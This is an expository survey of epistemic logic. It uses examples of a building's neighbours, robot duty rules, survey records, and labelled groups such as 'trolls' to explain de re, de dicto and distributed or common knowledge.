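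*Anonymous Public Announcements* (Ågotnes, Galimullin and colleagues, 2025) models such a note with one event for each person who might have written it. Each event can happen only if that person knows that what the note says is true. Only the two possible writers can tell their two events apart. The note differs from a public announcement that somebody knows about the sale, because in each world a particular person has written it, and that person knows who the writer is.

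Suppose Bo wrote the note. Ann knows that somebody who knew about the sale wrote it, but she doesn't know of any particular person that they did, so her knowledge of the writer is de dicto. Cy learns more from the same note because he knows that he didn't write it and that Ann couldn't have. That leaves Bo, so he knows of her that she wrote it, which is de re knowledge.

A writer can stay hidden from everybody only if at least three people could have written the note. Ågotnes and colleagues call an announcement safe if three people know its content, three people know that three people know it, and so on. If everyone takes it for granted that the writer wanted to stay anonymous, readers learn more than the note's content, because they can infer that the news had already spread this far. Bo could not have written a safe note about the sale, since only she and Cy knew about it.

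## When does it matter which kind of knowledge an agent has?

Ann can wave to her neighbour in case B and address a letter to her in case C. But she doesn't need to know her neighbour's face or name to have a reason to keep her music down at night. Even in case A, she knows that somebody lives next door who might be woken.

Ann can act with confidence if the same act would succeed in all of her epistemic alternatives. In case C, these are w1, where d1 lives next door and is named Bo, and w4, where d2 lives next door and is named Bo. Writing "Bo" on the envelope works in both, but waving to d1 works only in w1. In case B, the alternatives are w1 and w3. Waving to d1 works in both, but "Bo" would be the wrong name in w3. Turning the music down works in all four worlds of case A.

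De re knowledge is better for some tasks but not others. Knowing of someone that they are a neighbour implies knowing that there is one, but not what Ann knows in case C. A courier would rather have Bo's name than a glimpse of her on the landing. The broken robot could stop calling for help only if it knew something of one particular robot, but the police officer outside the building knew both thieves by sight and still couldn't follow messages about "Tokyo".

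Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *De re/de dicto distinction*, give an example in which the two kinds of knowledge call for different responses. A woman whose mother gave her up for adoption has asked a friend to trace the mother. In a park, she sits down next to an old woman who, unknown to both of them, is her mother. If the old woman mentions that she is ill, the daughter can say that she is sorry and recommend a doctor. If the friend instead texts her that her mother is ill, it would be strange for her to recommend a doctor to the old woman, but she has a reason to ask the friend for her mother's address.

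### Rules for robots and vehicles

Naumov and Pavlova start from duties that depend on what an agent is aware of. A well-mannered robot should not take the last piece of cake if it is aware that somebody else wants it. As with Ann's music, it doesn't matter who that person is. A machine should also apologise if it is aware that someone is offended, but an apology has to be addressed to someone. If it knows only that one of the people in the room is offended, the best it can do is apologise to the whole room.

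In another of their examples, a car's autopilot detects a siren and knows that one of the vehicles behind it is a police car, but not which one. That is enough for it to slow down, but to let only the police car past, it would have to find out which vehicle that was.

Their two rules about a security guard and robots of the i17 series differ in who must act as well as in what the guard must know. With g for the guard, the rules are:

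- ∀x (i17(x) ∧ K_g Present(x) → MustIntroduceItself(x))
- ∀x (K_g (Present(x) ∧ i17(x)) → MustReport(g))

The robot's rule does not require the guard to know that something is an i17. If her own rule did not require this either, she would have to report an i17 that she had mistaken for a floor cleaner, and she could not tell that she had to.

A duty is of little use if whoever has it can't tell when it applies. The guard can always tell when hers applies, because if she knows of a robot that it is an i17, she also knows that there is a robot she knows to be an i17. She can't always tell when the robot's rule applies, but she doesn't have to follow it. The robot presumably knows its own series, so it only has to find out whether the guard has noticed it.

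Naumov and Pavlova call the guard's knowledge in her own rule de dicto, because the description "i17" is part of what she knows. But the quantifier stands outside K_g, so the rule applies only if there is a particular robot that she knows to be an i17. Suppose she hears a noise that only an i17 makes and can't tell where it comes from. She knows that an i17 is present, but she doesn't know it of any robot, and the formula doesn't oblige her to report anything. That fits the wording of the rule, which concerns sightings. A supervisor who also wants to hear about noises needs the quantifier inside:

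K_g ∃x (Present(x) ∧ i17(x)) → MustReport(g)

Under a third rule, an i17 must "self-distract" (probably a slip for "self-destruct") if it becomes aware of someone who is aware of its presence. Naumov and Pavlova describe the robot's awareness as de dicto, but their formula again requires a particular individual whom the robot knows to have noticed it. If the robot hears a gasp in the dark, it knows that somebody has noticed it but not who. If the point of the rule is to stop other people from getting hold of the robot, a gasp should be enough to trigger it, and the formula is too weak.

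### Knowing about a record and knowing about a person

Sometimes it is better for people to have only one kind of knowledge. Jiang and Naumov imagine a technician at a clinic who tests a blood sample and finds that the patient is pregnant. The patient is the technician's neighbour, but the technician doesn't know that. The technician knows de dicto that the patient is pregnant, which is all the doctor asked for. If the technician could trace the sample to the neighbour, the technician would have de re knowledge about her, and she would lose her anonymity.

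Their definitions concern what anyone could work out from a record, such as one person's answers to a survey. Someone who sees the record has to reckon with every combination of a possible world and a person who would have given the same answers in that world. Call that person the respondent. If a woman named Ada gave the answers, the record supports

- *de dicto* knowledge that the respondent is pregnant if the respondent is pregnant in every such combination
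- *de re* knowledge that Ada is pregnant if Ada is pregnant in every such combination, whoever the respondent is
- *overt* knowledge that Ada is pregnant if she is pregnant in every such combination in which she is the respondent.

Overt knowledge is what someone could work out after seeing the record and learning that it was Ada's. The record is *traceable* if Ada is the respondent in every combination.

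Jiang and Naumov use three small surveys to show that these notions differ. The participants are two married couples, here called Ada and Ben, and Cleo and Dan. Dan is 25 and the others are 23. Everybody knows this and who lives where. Only Ada is pregnant, but an observer doesn't know beforehand whether Ada, Cleo, both or neither is.

The first survey asks for age, sex and whether the participant is pregnant. Ada's record is "23, female, yes". Someone who sees only this record can tell that the respondent is pregnant, but for all they know the respondent is Cleo and Ada isn't pregnant.

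The second survey asks for age, city and whether the participant's *family* is expecting a child. Ada and Ben live in Bath, and Cleo and Dan live in York. Ada and Ben both have the record "23, Bath, yes", so the respondent might be Ben, who is not pregnant. But Ada is pregnant whichever of them it is.

In the third survey the questions are the same, but Cleo has moved to Bath while Dan has stayed in York. The record "23, Bath, yes" might now be Cleo's, in a world where Ada isn't pregnant.

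| What Ada's record supports | De dicto: the respondent is pregnant | De re: Ada is pregnant | Overt: Ada is pregnant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | yes | no | yes |
| Second survey | no | yes | yes |
| Third survey | no | no | yes |

Jiang and Naumov remark that it may be surprising to find de re knowledge without de dicto knowledge, as in the second survey. This is possible because "de dicto knowledge" has two meanings. In one sense, it is knowledge that *somebody* is pregnant, which anyone who knows of Ada that she is pregnant also has. In Jiang and Naumov's sense, it is knowledge about *the respondent*, an expression that, like the name "Bo" in Ann's building, may refer to different people in different worlds. Likewise, in case B, Ann knows of Bo that she is a neighbour without knowing that whoever is named Bo is one.

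Jiang and Naumov use the method of truth sets to prove that none of the three kinds of knowledge (de re, de dicto and overt) can be defined from the other two, even with the help of traceability. They also give complete axioms. De re and de dicto knowledge each imply overt knowledge, and if the record is traceable, all three coincide.

They conclude that only de dicto knowledge preserves anonymity, but an observer who has it may have de re knowledge as well. In the first survey Ben is the only man of 23, so his record is traceable, and whatever an observer learns about the respondent is also knowledge about Ben. Making records untraceable isn't enough either. In the second survey nobody can trace "23, Bath, yes" to Ada, because Ben might have given the same answers, but everyone who sees it can work out that she is pregnant, even if the record is Ben's. To cover such cases, Jiang and Naumov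 propose another operator, for de re knowledge about some person, who need not be the one who filled in the form.

In the database literature, k-anonymity concerns whether one can narrow a record down to a group of k people. By this measure, Ada's records in the first two surveys are equally safe, since each could belong to exactly two people. But only the first leaves open which of two women is pregnant. Jiang and Naumov sketch separate operators for whether one can list k people who include the respondent and whether one can list k people at least one of whom is pregnant. They leave open how to axiomatise the two together.

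*An Epistemic Approach to Compositional Reasoning about Anonymity and Privacy* (2013) defines anonymity for acts instead of records. An act is anonymous up to a set of people, for a given observer, if for all the observer knows any of them might have done it. It is minimally anonymous if, for all the observer knows, the person who did it might not have done it. Minimal anonymity is the absence of de re knowledge. Bo's leaving the unsigned note about the sale of the building was minimally anonymous for Ann, who could not tell whether Bo or Cy had left it, but not for Cy.

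Whether somebody is anonymous may also depend on what they want to avoid. Barcz, Gryz and Wierzbicki, in *The Logical Structure of Intentional Anonymity*, object to equating anonymity with being unknown, because this leaves out a person's goal in seeking anonymity. They connect anonymity with traits that others can't link to one another. DeAngelo, for example, was safe as long as nobody linked the name "Night Stalker" to him. If Bo wants to avoid letters, she is still anonymous in case B. If she doesn't want Ann to recognise her in the street, she is anonymous in case C but not in case B.

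### Groups under a label

Labels such as "the police" or "the tenants whose leases end this year" apply to several people, so it also matters who in the group has the knowledge. Ågotnes and Wáng, in *Somebody Knows*, point out that English leaves the hearer to infer this. "The students know that the exam is today" suggests that every student does. "The police know who the killer is" requires only that one officer does. "The burglars know how to open the safe" may be true because one burglar knows where the safe is and another knows the combination. Logicians call this last kind distributed knowledge. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* defines it as what someone would know if they knew everything that each member of the group knows.

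Ågotnes and Wáng study "somebody knows" for groups whose members are listed one by one. If one officer knows the killer's name and another knows his address, somebody knows each fact, but perhaps nobody knows both. But if each of three facts is known to at least one of two officers, one of them must know at least two of the facts.

When a group is defined by a label instead of a list, people may also be unsure who is in it. *Revisiting Epistemic Logic with Names* (Bílková, Christoff and Roy, 2021) builds on a logic by Grove and Halpern with the operators "everyone with the label n knows" and "someone with the label n knows". At each world, these operators concern the people who have the label there. The paper's example has two people, whom we can call Fay and Gus, and the labels "Trump supporter" and "troll". Fay knows whether the House of Representatives impeached Trump but not whether he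 lost the election, and Gus knows whether he lost but not whether the House impeached him.

| World | Impeachment | Election | Trump supporters | Trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | yes | lost | Fay, Gus | nobody |
| t2 | yes | won | Fay | Gus |
| t3 | no | lost | Gus | Gus |
| t4 | no | won | nobody | Fay, Gus |

In t3, Gus is a troll and knows that Trump lost, so some troll knows this. But Gus can't rule out t1, where there are no trolls, so he doesn't know that he is a troll, and it is false that some troll knows that some troll knows that Trump lost. Gus knows that he himself knows Trump lost, but like the loudest tenant, he doesn't know that the label applies to him.

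People can fail to know that they belong to a group whenever membership depends on something they are unsure of. If a notice on the landing tells all tenants whose leases end this year to reply by June, a tenant who has forgotten the date on her lease may remember the notice word for word and still not reply, because she lacks the de se knowledge "I am one of them".

Moses and Tuttle dealt with this problem for groups of processors that work correctly. A processor may be unable to tell whether it is faulty, so their definition uses what it knows to be true *if* it is in the group. The tenant could reason the same way. If she knows that she must reply by June should her lease end this year, she can reply by then without knowing whether it does.

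A label may also apply to nobody. There are no trolls in t1, so it is trivially true there that every troll knows that Trump lost, and also that every troll knows that he won. A claim can therefore be false even if every troll knows it, but not if at least one troll knows it.

Bílková and colleagues add common knowledge among whoever fits a label, such as "supporter". Each step of "every supporter knows that every supporter knows" concerns whoever is a supporter in the world reached at that step. In t1 it is common knowledge among supporters that the House impeached Trump or he lost. Fay can't rule out t2, where she is the only supporter, and Gus can't rule out t3, where he is the only supporter. In t2 the only other world Fay can't rule out is t1, and the same is true of Gus in t3. The steps therefore never reach t4, where Trump won and there was no impeachment.

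However, this is not common knowledge between Fay and Gus as individuals, even though they are the only supporters in t1. Fay cannot rule out t2, and in t2 Gus could not rule out t4.

A fact can also be common knowledge in a group with fixed members without being common knowledge among trolls. In t2 Gus is the only troll, and he knows that Trump won. Whatever he knows is common knowledge in the group defined as Gus alone. But it is not common knowledge among trolls that Trump won, because Gus can't rule out t4, where Fay is also a troll and can't rule out t3, where Trump lost.

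Common knowledge matters in theories of social conventions and collective action, and Bílková and colleagues mention online movements whose members don't know exactly who the other members are. A plan for all supporters to turn up at noon can rely on common knowledge among supporters, even if few of them could list the others. But Fay's plan to meet Gus needs common knowledge between the two of them.

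For a group to have distributed knowledge of a claim, Bílková and colleagues require that the combined information of some people with the group's label establishes it. In t1 the supporters have distributed knowledge that the House impeached Trump and that he lost, because Fay knows one of these facts and Gus knows the other. To use this knowledge they have to find each other, which is harder. Fay can't rule out t2, where Gus is a troll and not a supporter, so there is no one else whom she knows to be a supporter and could ask.

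The paper gives complete axioms for common knowledge and for distributed knowledge, but not for a logic with both. The language also cannot state that everyone with one label has another, for example that all trolls are supporters.

Humml and Schröder (2022), in *Common Knowledge of Abstract Groups*, take a simpler approach, in which a group is everyone with a certain property and nobody is unsure who has it. Their example is "Doctors agree that smoking is bad for your health", which they read as a claim about common knowledge among doctors. Nobody could list all the doctors, and the sentence is meant to hold whichever doctors happen to be practising. Their formula works for any set of doctors, but in a given model the same people are doctors in every world, which is why they call their group descriptions de re. With this restriction, they get complete axioms and a decidable logic that is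 no harder to decide than the usual one with listed groups. They can't express "people who know one thing also know another", because who knows something can change from world to world.

This suits a profession with a public register better than it suits trolls, but it leaves something out even with doctors. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a fellow train passenger starts giving you medical advice. You trust doctors but not strangers, and you don't know that this stranger is a doctor. In Humml and Schröder's logic you would know that he or she is, and you might take the advice.
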